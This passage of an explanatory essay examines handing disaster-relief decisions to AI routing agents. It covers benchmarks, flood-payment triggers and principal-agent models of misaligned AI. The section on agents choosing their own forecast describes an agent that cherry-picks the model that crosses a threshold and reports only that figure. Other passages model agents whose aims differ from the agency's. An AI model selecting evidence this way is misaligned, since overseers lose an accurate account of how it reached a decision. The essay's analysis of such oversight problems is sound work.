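A specialist would violate this contract if it returned a paragraph about flooding instead of a map, or if it drew the map without opening the forecast. The system can detect either violation before another agent builds on the result. But a map that meets all the requirements passes even if the forecast behind it is wrong.

The contracts also solve a problem in training. Developers often reward every agent in a team when the final answer is right. An agent that made a mistake then gets the same reward as the colleague that repaired it, and may learn to repeat the mistake. Hasan and colleagues therefore also scored each agent on its own steps:

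step score = 1 − (failed checks ÷ all checks)

A specialist that failed one of five checks would score 0.8 for that step, regardless of how the rest of the team did. Its total reward combined these step scores with the success of the whole task, minus a penalty for long or repetitive runs.

This reinforcement learning was the second stage of training. In the first, a teacher model proposed corrections to mistakes the agents had made, and the agents learned only from those that passed automatic checks, including a check that they agreed with the known answer.

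| System (June 2026) | Correct answers | Runs with the wrong specialist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, working alone | 62% | does not apply |
| Team of small models, untrained | 23% | 38% |
| The same team after learning from corrections | 82% | 2.5% |
| The same team after reinforcement learning as well | 90% | 2% |

The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, is free for anyone to download and got only 2.5% of the answers right when working alone. Dividing the work therefore helped even before training, but it also caused new problems. For example, the untrained team replanned needlessly in 78% of its runs. Nearly all the improvement in choosing specialists came from the corrections.

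The comparison with GPT-5.5 needs more care because the team of small models had trained on 2,629 tasks from the same benchmark before being tested on the 292 test tasks. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, received only instructions and descriptions of the tools. The result shows how much practice on a known kind of task can help, but not that the small models would do better in an unfamiliar disaster. OpenAI has also released stronger models since June 2026, so a single model can probably now exceed 62%.

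GPT-5.5 answered correctly 62% of the time, but its tools matched the reference sequence in only 21% of cases, even when order didn't count. Hasan and colleagues conclude that it often reached the right answer without valid use of the tools. That may be true, but their measure can't establish it, because they count every mismatch as an error in choosing tools, and there may be several sound ways to measure a flooded area. GeoFaham's benchmark accepts different methods for this reason. An auditor reconstructing a decision would need to know whether the agent had misused its tools or used a different valid method.

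### Where the routing goes wrong

Hasan and colleagues classify the mistakes that agents make on these tasks, and Danish and colleagues describe others specific to maps and dates. The following table applies the main mistakes to the flood agency. The last column is a judgement about what would expose each one, which neither team tested in this form.

| Error | How it might look in the flood case | What could expose it |
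|---|---|---|
| Incomplete plan | The agent never checks which roads will stay open | Comparing the plan with the agency's question |
| Wrong specialist | The image specialist guesses an area that the map specialist should measure | A fixed list of which specialist may use which tool |
| Wrong arguments | The right forecast model runs for the wrong date or district | Automatic checks on dates, places and units |
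| Stale data | The population figures are older than a large resettlement | A date beside every figure |
| Stopping too early | The agent writes its proposal before the last district's forecast arrives | A list of unfinished steps |
| Looping | The agent sends the same failed request again and again | A limit on repeated requests |
| Unsupported synthesis | The final text contains a number that no specialist produced | Tracing each number back to a stored result |

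Stale data can be hard to spot even when an agent cites its sources. In the Alaska answer that received full marks, the household incomes are labeled 2023, but the link next to them is to a census table with 2019 in its identifier, so a reader can't tell from the answer which year the incomes describe.

Unsupported synthesis is more dangerous than a failed tool because the work before it may be correct. In one GeoDisaster task, the untrained team had to report how much of a scene in Ghana was under water. Its mapping tool correctly returned a flood percentage of 0.536728, or about half of one percent, but the orchestrator's final answer was 53.67%, a hundred times too high. The tool had also given the flooded area, about 0.14 square kilometres, so anyone who knew the size of the scene could have noticed the error. Someone who read only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

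Training did not remove mistakes of judgement. In another task, the agents had to find the quarter of a scene with the largest area of severely damaged buildings. The fully trained team opened the right images, used the right labels and extracted the right statistics, but chose the quarter with the largest number of severely damaged buildings. A relief fund that pays for floor space may put a district with a few large apartment blocks first, while one that pays per building may favour a village of small houses. This task specified the measure, but policy questions often don't, and then nobody can mark the agent's choice as an error.

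### How errors add up

A routing agent can be very reliable at each step and still make a mistake somewhere in most long runs. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, the probability that a run of n steps contains no error is

P = pⁿ

If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a five-step run has about a 90% chance of containing no errors (0.98⁵), and a thirty-step run about 55% (0.98³⁰). Both lengths are realistic, since GeoDisaster's tasks require an average of five tool calls but about 29 turns of conversation between the agents and their tools.

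Neither assumption holds exactly. Errors are often linked, because an agent that starts with the wrong district boundary will probably use it in every later step. At the same average error rate, linked errors leave more runs error-free than the formula predicts, but the runs that go wrong contain more mistakes. An agency that pays out money based on a single run may prefer scattered small errors to a few proposals that are wrong throughout.

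Repairs change the result more. Suppose checks catch and fix a share c of all errors as they happen. The chance of an unrepaired error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), so

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If each step is 98% accurate and a run has thirty steps, checks that catch half of the errors raise the share of clean runs from 55% to 74%. Checks that catch nine in ten raise it to 94%. Without checks, each step would have to be 99.8% accurate to reach 94%.

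The formula also shows why testing single steps can mislead. In GeoDisaster, GPT-5.5 chose a suitable tool at 96% of its steps. Five independent choices at that rate would all be right about 81% of the time, yet only 21% of its runs matched the reference set of tools. Part of the difference may come from valid alternative methods. A step-by-step score can also miss steps the agent should have taken but didn't.

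### Which errors an agent can repair

In a November 2026 study, Danish and colleagues measured how often GeoFaham hit errors and recovered from them. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, filled every role, 61% of runs hit an error. The system recovered in about 90% of those runs, so 94% of all runs finished with no unrepaired error. When the newer GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o only for planning, just as many runs hit errors, but the system recovered from all of them. With GPT-5.1 in every role, the share of runs with errors fell to 29%, and the system again recovered every time.

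These figures cover failures that the software can detect, such as a tool that crashes or a search that returns nothing. A run can recover from all of them and still give a wrong answer. With GPT-5.1 in most roles, GeoFaham recovered from every detected error, but in a separate comparison the same setup scored 0.90 for accurate and complete answers, so some mistakes evidently got past the checks. The error in the Ghana task also got past them, since no tool failed and the answer had the form of a percentage.

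In that comparison, Danish and colleagues gave GeoFaham and three general coding agents the same 40 tasks, based on 17 real disasters, with the same data and software. GeoFaham scored 0.940 overall, against 0.879 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 0.837 for Claude Code and 0.780 for OpenCode. Its largest leads over the best competitor were 12 points for choosing the right data and 14 points for keeping to the right place and period. On whether the code was correct, GeoFaham scored 0.922, slightly below the best competitor's 0.934.

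This is good evidence that specialised routing helps, but the same team designed the system and the benchmark, and a language model, GPT-5.2, did the marking. The coding agents also ran on older models. Codex used GPT-5.1, although Hasan and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5 five months earlier. Newer models might choose data better without special instructions and so narrow the gap. In GeoFaham's own tests, which used a different marking scheme, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 only in the planning role raised the overall score from 0.81 to 0.91.

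### Asking the same question twice

Public agencies often ask close variants of the same question. The flood agency might ask about twenty districts, changing only the name, and would expect the agent to treat them alike. But Earth AI's agent didn't always handle even identical requests equally well. In the crisis test by Bell and colleagues, it earned full marks in all ten runs of a prompt about extreme heat, but its scores on two prompts about flood forecasts varied widely from run to run. An agent this inconsistent might use one method for the town and another for the district upstream.

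The agency could run each question several times and compare the answers. This would have exposed the problem in Alaska, where two runs in ten failed. It would also show when a specialist is unstable. When Bell and colleagues asked which schools and shops the 2023 wildfire on Maui had damaged, the agent reasoned the same way each time, but its list changed whenever the image model marked different parts of the town as burned. Repetition can't reveal an error that all the runs share. If every run uses a population map that undercounts the rural district, they will all produce the same wrong amount.

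### What the benchmarks leave out

An agency choosing an agent by its published benchmark scores will find few scores that fit its needs. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a useful benchmark would include. Its tasks should be realistic, should come from public administration or be subject to the same legal demands, and should form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it works equally well for different groups of people.

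A review of more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks found none that met all of these criteria. About 21% reported cost, 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, and only one paper reported both. Just eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, logistics and climate finance.

A language model did most of the classification, after the researchers had refined its instructions on 54 papers they labelled themselves. It agreed poorly with them on whether a benchmark tested a whole process. It counted 27% of the papers as meeting this criterion, while they counted 9%. Because the model was more lenient, a stricter reading would be unlikely to find a benchmark that met every requirement.

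The study dates from January 2026, before GeoDisaster and GeoFaham's benchmark appeared. Both do well on process because their tasks have many dependent steps and use real disaster data. They also partly report running costs by counting tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. GeoFaham used about 106,000 tokens per task and Codex about 795,000. Neither GeoDisaster nor GeoFaham's benchmark reports whether an agent makes more mistakes about some communities than about others.

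Earth AI's developers published one relevant result, though it comes from a test of their specialist population model and not of the agent. They measured how well the model could fill in missing figures for regions within 17 countries. For population density, it explained 88% of the variation between regions in the United States and 52% in Nigeria. A routing agent that used the model in both countries would get much poorer estimates for Nigeria, but its answers might look equally confident.

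The flood agency could run its own test on twenty past floods for which it knows where the water went and who needed help, giving the agent only the information available three days before each flood. Running each case ten times would show how often the proposed payments changed between runs. The agency could then compare the errors for towns with those for rural districts. It would need reliable records for both, but the districts with the worst population maps may also have the worst records of past floods, so someone might have to visit them and ask residents what happened.

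## Rules that turn a forecast into action

Even an agent that has been tested on past floods gives a flood agency only a probability, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before releasing any money. Some governments and aid organisations agree long before the forecast on a trigger, such as the water level that closes the Maeslant Barrier, on what will happen when it is reached, and on who will pay. Officials have therefore already delegated some far-reaching decisions, often to rules that fit on one page.

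### How likely the flood must be

Forecasters have a simple test for when to act, the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the flood came, and p the probability of the flood. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes, and avoids pL on average. It is therefore worth acting when

p > C / L

Suppose the agency's 2 million would avoid 10 million in losses if a flood came. The threshold is then 2/10, or 20%. At a forecast of 30%, paying costs 2 million and avoids 3 million in losses on average, so the agency gains 1 million on average. Over ten such alarms, it would expect to spend 20 million and avoid 30 million in losses, even though no flood would come in about seven of them. A director who acted only on forecasts above 50%, in order to be right more often than wrong, would give up the gain on every forecast between 20% and 50%.

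The cost of acting (C) and the loss it would avoid (L) both depend on judgements that a forecaster can't make. If the same 2 million could avoid 3 million of losses in the next basin, spending it here costs 3 million, and the probability threshold for acting rises from 20% to 30%. L depends on whose losses are counted and how they are valued. At market prices, the damage to one flooded warehouse can count for more than the loss of a hundred families' goats.

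### Paying before the flood

"Anticipatory action" is help that aid agencies agree on in advance and deliver before a predicted disaster or its worst effects. The UN's version involves OCHA, its office for coordinating humanitarian aid, and CERF, its central emergency fund. CERF (2025) describes the agreements, called frameworks, as having four parts: a trigger, an action plan, money set aside, and a plan for learning from the result. They cover shocks that occur roughly once every three to five years. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses each commitment, usually for two years at first. By November 2025, the commitments totalled $124.7 million for 25 frameworks in 20 countries.

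Bangladesh has one of the oldest frameworks, for floods on the Jamuna river. Both of its stages depend on the river at a single gauging station, Bahadurabad. The readiness stage uses GloFAS, the European Commission's global flood forecast, and the activation stage uses forecasts from Bangladesh's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. The 2020 thresholds below come from the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* and from *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026). The later ones come from the Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025).

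| Stage | Threshold in 2020 | Threshold as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness, about 10 days ahead | Over 50% chance that the flow passes 100,000 cubic metres per second (a 1-in-5-year flow) over three days | Over 50% chance of a 1-in-10-year flow |
| Activation, up to 5 days ahead | Forecast level 0.85 metres above the official danger level, or 20.35 metres | Forecast level 0.85 metres above the danger level |

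In 2020, the readiness forecast could also come from the national centre's 15-day model. Raising the threshold from a 1-in-5-year to a 1-in-10-year flow triggers readiness less often and only for worse floods. This is a policy decision about which floods deserve early money, and it also puts the Bangladesh threshold outside CERF's usual range.

The rule worked quickly in Bangladesh in 2020. The Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. On 4 July the river forecast crossed the readiness threshold, which automatically released money to the agencies, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. The activation threshold was reached on 11 July, and the World Food Programme began sending cash on 14 July. By comparison, CERF cash in 2019 reached people about 100 days after the flood peaked.

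Once such a rule is running, officials have few chances to stop it. Under the Bangladesh cyclone protocol in OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025), CERF releases the full amount three to five days before landfall, when the forecast meets the readiness criteria. The agencies may spend it only on preparations until the forecast crosses a second threshold. They can then carry out the whole plan "with no further approval required".

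People still check whether the forecast has reached the threshold. A monitoring team watches the forecasts and notifies the agencies, and could presumably delay a payment by questioning the data. When Nigeria's flood framework paid out in September 2025, the government's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecasts, according to the Anticipation Hub (2025). But an official who thinks the payment itself is a bad idea needs to object while the framework is still a draft.

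The Red Cross works in a similar way. Its international federation, the IFRC, agrees on plans in advance with each national society. Much of a plan's cost can come before any flood. The IFRC's *Nigeria*, an annual report on one such plan, gives a budget of 220,000 Swiss francs, of which 206,573 was for stocking supplies and yearly preparations.

Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, allows a rough comparison between a rule and a fresh decision. Cuba had a framework, and OCHA activated it and released $4 million within four minutes of the forecast reaching the thresholds, five days before landfall, though supplying tents and water tanks took longer. Jamaica had no framework. OCHA's data centre warned on 23 October that the storm would be historic for the island, and it struck on the 28th. CERF allocated $4 million for Jamaica in response to the damage, although the warning still saved several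 days.

A fund that has promised to pay must do so even after many disasters in the same year. CERF has 25 frameworks, each with a one-in-three to one-in-five chance of activation, so it should expect five to eight activations a year, but a climate pattern such as El Niño can trigger many at once. In November 2026 the UN launched insurance that provides up to $40 million in extra funding in such years, according to WAM's *UN launches insurance scheme providing up to $40 million* (2026).

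Anticipatory action remains a small part of humanitarian aid. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, puts the share at less than 0.5%, citing the research organisation Development Initiatives (Devinit). Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* gives 0.4% for 2022 and 0.7% for 2023, with part of the increase due to fuller data. The newspaper may have used the 2022 figure or counted only money spent. Frameworks had $305 million available in 2023 and paid out $198 million, about 0.45% of all aid. In 2025, agencies released almost $120 million in 146 activations and reached 9.6 million people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). That is about $12.50 per person.

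### What the early money achieved

In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna. Pople and colleagues made a non-randomized comparison of 6,803 of these households with 2,235 that were on the same lists but got nothing. The agency had time to contract only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so it left out people whose bKash accounts were inactive, blocked or wrongly recorded.

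Ten to twelve weeks later, children had eaten at least three meals the previous day in about 84% of the households that received the payment and 80% of those that did not. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 2.4 with the payment and 2.0 without it. The paid households had also prepared more, with about 21% having moved their livestock to safety, compared with 17% of the unpaid households. The money may have helped them prepare, or it may have acted as a warning, since only 60% of the unpaid households recalled receiving a warning.

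The biggest effect is also the least certain. In a later survey of 1,441 households, people who had received the cash were 62% less likely to recall an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported 36%. The comparison is also imperfect, because people with working accounts had slightly more schooling and may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The results held up when Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, although the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

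That study compared early cash with no cash. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) compared early cash with late cash, and did assign the timing at random, across 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Every recipient got $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. The early group received the money a few days after the flood peak in Nepal and two days before it in Bangladesh. The main comparison group waited a month to six weeks.

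While the second group was still waiting, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and relied less on coping strategies such as skipping meals. Its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Once both groups had their money, the differences mostly disappeared. Christian and colleagues count the early weeks as a pure gain, since the early group did no worse afterwards. That seems right for these two floods, but the gain lasted only weeks, and the difference in diet was only marginally significant.

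Both studies examined floods that occurred, so neither shows the consequences of a false alarm. Christian and colleagues also chose all the households before the flood, so their trial could not test whether waiting would have let the agency find the worst-hit families. Still, the studies suggest two changes to the flood agency's threshold.

The rule could instead compare paying early with paying late, since an agency that waits can still help. Suppose a late payment would avoid 6 million of the 10 million in losses. If p is the probability of a flood, paying early gains 10p − 2 million on average. Waiting gains 4p million, because the agency then spends its 2 million only if the flood comes. Paying early is better only when p is above one third. At a forecast of 30%, the agency would gain 1 million by paying now and 1.2 million by waiting, so the original 20% rule would make it pay too soon.

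The other change lowers the threshold. As Pople and colleagues point out, money sent before a flood that never arrives still goes to poor people, who mostly spend it on food. If that is worth 1 million, a false alarm wastes only half the payment. With both changes, paying early gains 9p − 1 million and waiting gains 4p million, which brings the threshold back to 20%. These figures are invented, but an agency could estimate its own from trials like these, and should do so before it gives an agent a threshold.

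### Missed floods and miscalibrated forecasts

Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed events, or disasters that come without an alarm. OCHA's cyclone protocol includes an "observational trigger" for missed events. If a cyclone stays below the forecast thresholds but causes severe harm in the target districts, the agencies may still spend all the money, although the help comes late.

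A trigger can also miss because it measures the wrong thing. A cyclone with moderate winds may still bring disastrous rain, so Fiji's revised framework has rainfall triggers as well as wind triggers, as FBC News' *Fiji receives disaster preparedness funding* reports. A trigger can also fire too late. During flash floods in Bangladesh in April 2026, a working group confirmed that a river had reached the activation trigger on the same day a bulletin showed crop fields already under water, according to WFP.

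The cost-loss rule also assumes that the forecast is calibrated, so that, for example, a flood follows about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance of one. If it isn't, an agency can follow the rule correctly and still lose money or miss a gain. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance when the true frequency is 15%. The agency pays, expecting to gain 1 million, but loses half a million on average (0.15 × 10 − 2 = −0.5). If the model forecasts 15% when the true frequency is 30%, the agency doesn't pay and forgoes an average gain of 1 million.

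An agency can correct a consistent error in a model's forecasts by moving its threshold for action. If floods follow only 20% of the model's 40% forecasts, an agency that wants to act at a 20% chance of flooding should act when the model gives 40%. But the agency needs many past forecasts to measure the error, and the events that matter are rare. Twenty years of records contain about four 1-in-5-year floods, too few to tell a true 20% chance from a true 30% chance.

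The second stage in Bangladesh uses no probability, which makes the problem harder to see. The national centre forecasts a single water level, which is either above or below 20.35 metres. How often a flood follows depends on how accurate the forecasts are at that station. Pople and colleagues found them very accurate there, but warned that the case for acting early weakens as accuracy falls. In parts of South Sudan that have no usable trigger, river observations and expert analysis guide early action instead, according to allAfrica's *United Kingdom Funding Helps Protect South Sudan From Anticipated Climate Shocks*.

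### Satellite alerts and embargoes in the Amazon

Brazil uses satellite images to decide where to enforce its forest laws. Since 2004 its space research institute has run DETER, a system that compares recent images and sends alerts about new clearings to Ibama, the federal environmental agency. Ibama can then fine the owner or embargo the cleared land, which forbids using it so that the forest can regrow. It has imposed some embargoes remotely, based on images and land records, before any inspector visited. Since 2008, lenders have also had to check that borrowers in the Amazon comply with environmental rules before granting subsidised farm credit.

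*DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) used cloud cover to test the effect of enforcement. DETER's satellites could not see through clouds, so cloudier municipalities got fewer fines for reasons unrelated to how farmers behaved. More clearing followed where clouds had weakened enforcement. *The Effect of Rural Credit on Deforestation* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2020) found that the credit rule substantially reduced clearing, mainly in municipalities where cattle ranching dominates. Neither study isolates the effect of remote embargoes, but both suggest that consequences tied to monitoring can change what landowners do.

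The main dispute is over what an image can prove. An image can show that trees are gone, but not who removed them or whether the owner had a permit, and boundaries in the land register can overlap. Landowners argue that Ibama should inspect the site or hear them first. The argument for acting remotely is that clearing continues while inspectors travel, and that an owner with valid papers can ask Ibama to lift the embargo.

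In terms of the cost-loss rule, the two sides are arguing about who bears C. A false flood alarm loses the agency money and gives some to poor families, whereas a false deforestation alert loses the agency very little but may deprive a farmer of a season's credit. An agency that counted only its own costs would therefore set the embargo threshold far too low. But Ibama can lift an embargo within months, and nobody can restore an old forest in that time. That justifies a fairly low threshold for a temporary embargo, provided that owners can get mistakes corrected quickly.

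### Eva, a rule that learned

When the Greek government reopened its borders in the summer of 2020, it could test only a minority of arriving travellers for COVID-19, and it didn't know which were most likely to carry the virus. From August to November it used Eva, a system that chose whom to test at every border crossing. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*.

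Travellers filled in a form before arriving. Eva grouped them by where they came from, their age and their sex, and estimated the share of infected people in each group from recent tests. For small groups it borrowed information from the others. In simplified form, the estimate is

(a + positive tests) / (a + b + all tests)

where a and b describe what the other groups suggest before anyone in this group has taken a test. Suppose a is 1 and b is 99, a starting guess of 1%. A group with 12 positives in 900 tests then gets an estimate of 13/1000, or 1.3%. A group with no tests stays at 1%, but its true rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

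If Eva had always tested the group with the highest estimate, it would never have learned about the second group. It therefore set aside some tests for groups with little data and used the rest where it predicted the most infections. Results came back within a day or two and changed the next allocation. Officials delegated the choice of which travellers to test, but they set the number of tests, the information Eva could use and the aim of finding as many infected travellers as possible.

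Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the season. It found an estimated 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on countries' published case figures would have. These estimates come from reweighting Eva's own test results, because Greece didn't run the other methods alongside it. They count only infections found and don't measure how many later infections Greece avoided.

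Eva could learn because feedback was fast and plentiful. A flood agency that pays out on a 1-in-5-year trigger gets only one useful result every few years, so a system that adjusted its own flood threshold after each season would mostly be reacting to chance.

### When an agent picks the forecast

In the flood frameworks, people choose the forecast as carefully as the threshold. Planners in Bangladesh used GloFAS for the readiness stage partly because no other openly available model predicted the river ten days ahead and for three days running, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data then tested the two Bangladesh models separately and together, and the agencies revised the thresholds in response. The Anticipation Hub reports that Nigeria's framework also names its sources, GloFAS and Google's Flood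 Hub. Thresholds like these apply only to particular models. WFP gives 3,132 cubic metres per second as the forecast flow behind the Nigerian payment in 2025. That flow may indicate a serious flood in one model and an ordinary wet week in another that tends to forecast higher flows.

If a routing agent may choose its forecast at run time, the agency still agrees on the threshold in advance, but no longer on which forecast the agent will compare with it. Suppose the threshold is 20% and three respectable models give 12%, 18% and 30%. An agent that uses the highest forecast pays out, and one that uses the middle forecast doesn't. Both can truthfully report that they followed the rule, and a director who sees only "30%, threshold 20%" won't know that the other two forecasts were below the threshold.

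Letting an agent choose among models also increases false alarms, even if every model is sound. If each of three models gives a false alarm in 10% of seasons, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so in 27% of seasons (1 − 0.9³). Real models share weather data, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%. An agent that searches until it finds a forecast above the threshold will pay out more often than the agency intended, while one that searches for reasons to wait will miss more floods.

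An agency that fixes the forecast model in advance could also name a backup in case the first one fails, and test a separate threshold for each. If neither is available, the agent would have to stop and ask. If a better forecast appears mid-season, the agent could still report it to the director.

Aid agencies currently make such changes slowly. According to the IFRC, the Bangladesh Red Crescent asked to keep its existing flood plan until 31 October 2026 because work on a new one was taking longer than planned. That work included aligning thresholds and a review by the national forecasting agencies. An agent free to choose between models could switch forecasts in seconds, during a flood, without any of those agencies knowing.

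## When handing over a decision can be expected to pay

An agency might still let an agent choose its own forecast if the agent's choices were good enough to make up for the loss of control. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in firms, where a manager may leave a decision to an employee who knows more about it but wants something slightly different.

### Better knowledge, different aims

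Suppose the flood agency's director must decide how much to send to one district. As far as the director can tell, the right sum is equally likely to be any figure between 0.8 and 1.2 million dollars. The director's best guess is 1 million, which will be wrong by 100,000 on average. A local officer knows the right sum exactly but favours the district, and would always send 50,000 too much. If only the size of the error matters, the director should let the officer decide.

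The director could instead ask the officer for the figure and then decide. But an officer who expects the director to follow the advice will add 50,000 to it. If the director subtracts 50,000, the officer will add 100,000, and so on. In the end the director can believe the officer only about whether the right sum is above or below 900,000. Acting on that leaves an average error of 62,500, which is better than guessing but worse than the 50,000 error from letting the officer decide. In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein showed that handing over a decision generally beats asking for advice if the difference in aims is small compared with what the person delegating doesn't know.

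The economist Bengt Holmström studied cases where the principal lets the other person choose only within limits. If the director caps the payment at 1.15 million, the officer's average error falls to about 44,000, because the cap reduces the overpayment when the right sum is high.

In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever makes the decision in practice. A director who signs every proposal for lack of time to study it has only formal authority. In their model, giving employees formal authority as well can be beneficial because people who expect to decide work harder to gather information. An AI agent does not need that incentive, so this reason to delegate does not apply to it. The agency's own analysts may also put less effort into studying the river basin once they no longer influence the payments.

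The director knew that the officer's bias was 50,000. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the classic models assume such knowledge, which is unrealistic for AI systems. If the bias were equally likely to be zero or 250,000, the average error without a cap would be 125,000, and the director would do better to guess.

### When the agent's aims are uncertain

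Herrmann and colleagues model a principal who is unsure how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and how wide its "reach" is, meaning the range of decisions and actions open to it. Their main result distinguishes a principal who would let the agent make any decision from one who hands over a particular kind of decision.

Delegating everything requires what they call total trust, even if the agent has exactly the principal's aims. For every quantity X and every level t,

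E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is the principal's own expectation. If the director learns only that the agent expects at least 3 million in flood damage, the director must then expect at least 3 million too. The same must hold for crop prices, the number of people at risk, and anything else on which a decision might depend. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that total trust is both necessary and sufficient here.

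The requirement is even stricter if the agent's aims may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who learned the agent's beliefs and aims would have to agree with the agent's preferences between all possible actions. A flood agent that shared the director's priorities on everything except how to treat seasonal workers would not meet this requirement.

Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, an agent gives a 60% chance of rain whenever rain is coming and 40% whenever it isn't. The principal has no information and thinks the chance is 50%. Someone will offer a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, at a price the principal doesn't yet know. At 45 cents, the principal would buy the ticket blindly and gain 5 cents on average. The agent would buy it only when rain was coming, and gain 27.5 cents on average. At 90 cents, the agent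 would never buy, although a principal who knew that a 60% forecast meant certain rain would want the ticket whenever the agent gave that forecast. Despite this disagreement, the principal does at least as well at every price by delegating as by deciding without information.

A mismatch in aims can also cancel out the benefit of better knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it. She always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But half the time Bob values every result at 4 more than Alice does, so he always opens the box and she still averages 2. The other half, he values every result at 3 less than she does and leaves the box shut too often. Overall, delegating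 to Bob lowers Alice's average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

Reach can reverse that answer. To include it, Herrmann and colleagues score a decision-maker by the expected losses from wrong choices minus the expected gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. The principal delegates if

S(agent, on the decisions it would face) ≤ S(principal, on the decisions she would face)

In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims, and each faces one of their boxes at random. Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9, so she should let Bob decide and could pay him a fee to do so. She could even gain by delegating to someone who tries to harm her, provided the worst he can do is better than the best she can do.

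The same applies to a flood agent that can pay 50,000 households overnight. It could help families whom staff would reach too late, but it could also make 50,000 wrong payments before staff arrived in the morning. An agency can keep some of the benefit and limit the damage with a cap like Holmström's, such as a maximum hourly payout.

Real agents fit this model only roughly. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides hold consistent beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best, but acknowledge that systems built on neural networks often don't. Their scoring method also covers single choices to accept or refuse, whereas a routing agent makes dozens of linked choices before it proposes a payment. They argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify with a perfectly consistent agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. That seems right, and it supports giving an agent a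 list of permitted decisions instead of general authority.

### A condition with numbers

For one kind of decision, a simple condition captures most of this. Let e₀ be the error rate without delegation, e₁ the agent's error rate, and H the harm per error. Let m be the chance that the agent acts on the wrong values, M the cost if it does, and K the cost of checking its work. Delegation pays on average if

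(e₀ − e₁) × H > m × M + K

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency's staff make a serious error in 10% of their relief decisions and an AI agent does so in 6%. If each error does $50 million of harm, the agent avoids an average of $2 million of harm per decision (0.04 × $50 million). But the agent also has a 2% chance of acting on mismatched values, which would cost $60 million, so the expected loss is $1.2 million. Checks cost another $0.3 million. Delegating therefore gains the agency $0.5 million per decision. If the chance of a mismatch were 4%, the expected loss would be $2.4 million and the agency would lose $0.7 million per decision.

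Delegation breaks even if the chance of a mismatch is about 2.8%, or if the agent's error rate is 7% instead of 6%. An agency would therefore have to know both figures to within about a percentage point.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without delegation. Staff who receive the agent's forecast but still make the decision might err in 7% of cases instead of 10%. Delegating would then avoid only 0.5 million of harm but cost 1.5 million. Like the cost-loss rule for flood payments, the condition can lead to the wrong choice if the best alternative is left out.

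An average error rate can hide large differences between tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who knows how large an AI system's errors are on each task. This user delegates a task x only if the error V(x) is no greater than a tolerance q, because the benefit is

U(x) = 1 − V(x)/q

which is negative for any larger error. Suppose the agent errs in 2% of decisions about well-mapped districts, which make up two thirds of the total, and in 14% of the rest. Its average is still 6%. If staff err in 10% of both, delegating the first kind gains 2.5 million per decision and delegating the second loses 3.5 million. The agency should hand over only the well-mapped districts.

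Users rarely know the agent's error on each task. Under the same model, this is a reason to use a cautious upper estimate, since one bad failure can outweigh many small gains. For districts where the agent has little track record, that estimate would be high and staff would keep the decision.

### What checking costs and what it can catch

The effort and expense of checking an agent's work depend largely on the task. Tomašev and colleagues emphasise verifiability, or how hard and expensive it is to confirm that a result is right. If anyone can check a result easily, as with a mathematical proof, the person delegating needs little trust in the agent. If checking takes experts a long time, the agent must either be very trustworthy or have expensive oversight.

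Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting any task that is hard to verify until each part can be checked. In the flood case, the agency can compare the district boundaries with official maps and the population figures with a census. But no further splitting will let it check whether the town or the poorer district should come first. Tomašev and colleagues accept that tasks with subjective aims typically need a person to specify the values.

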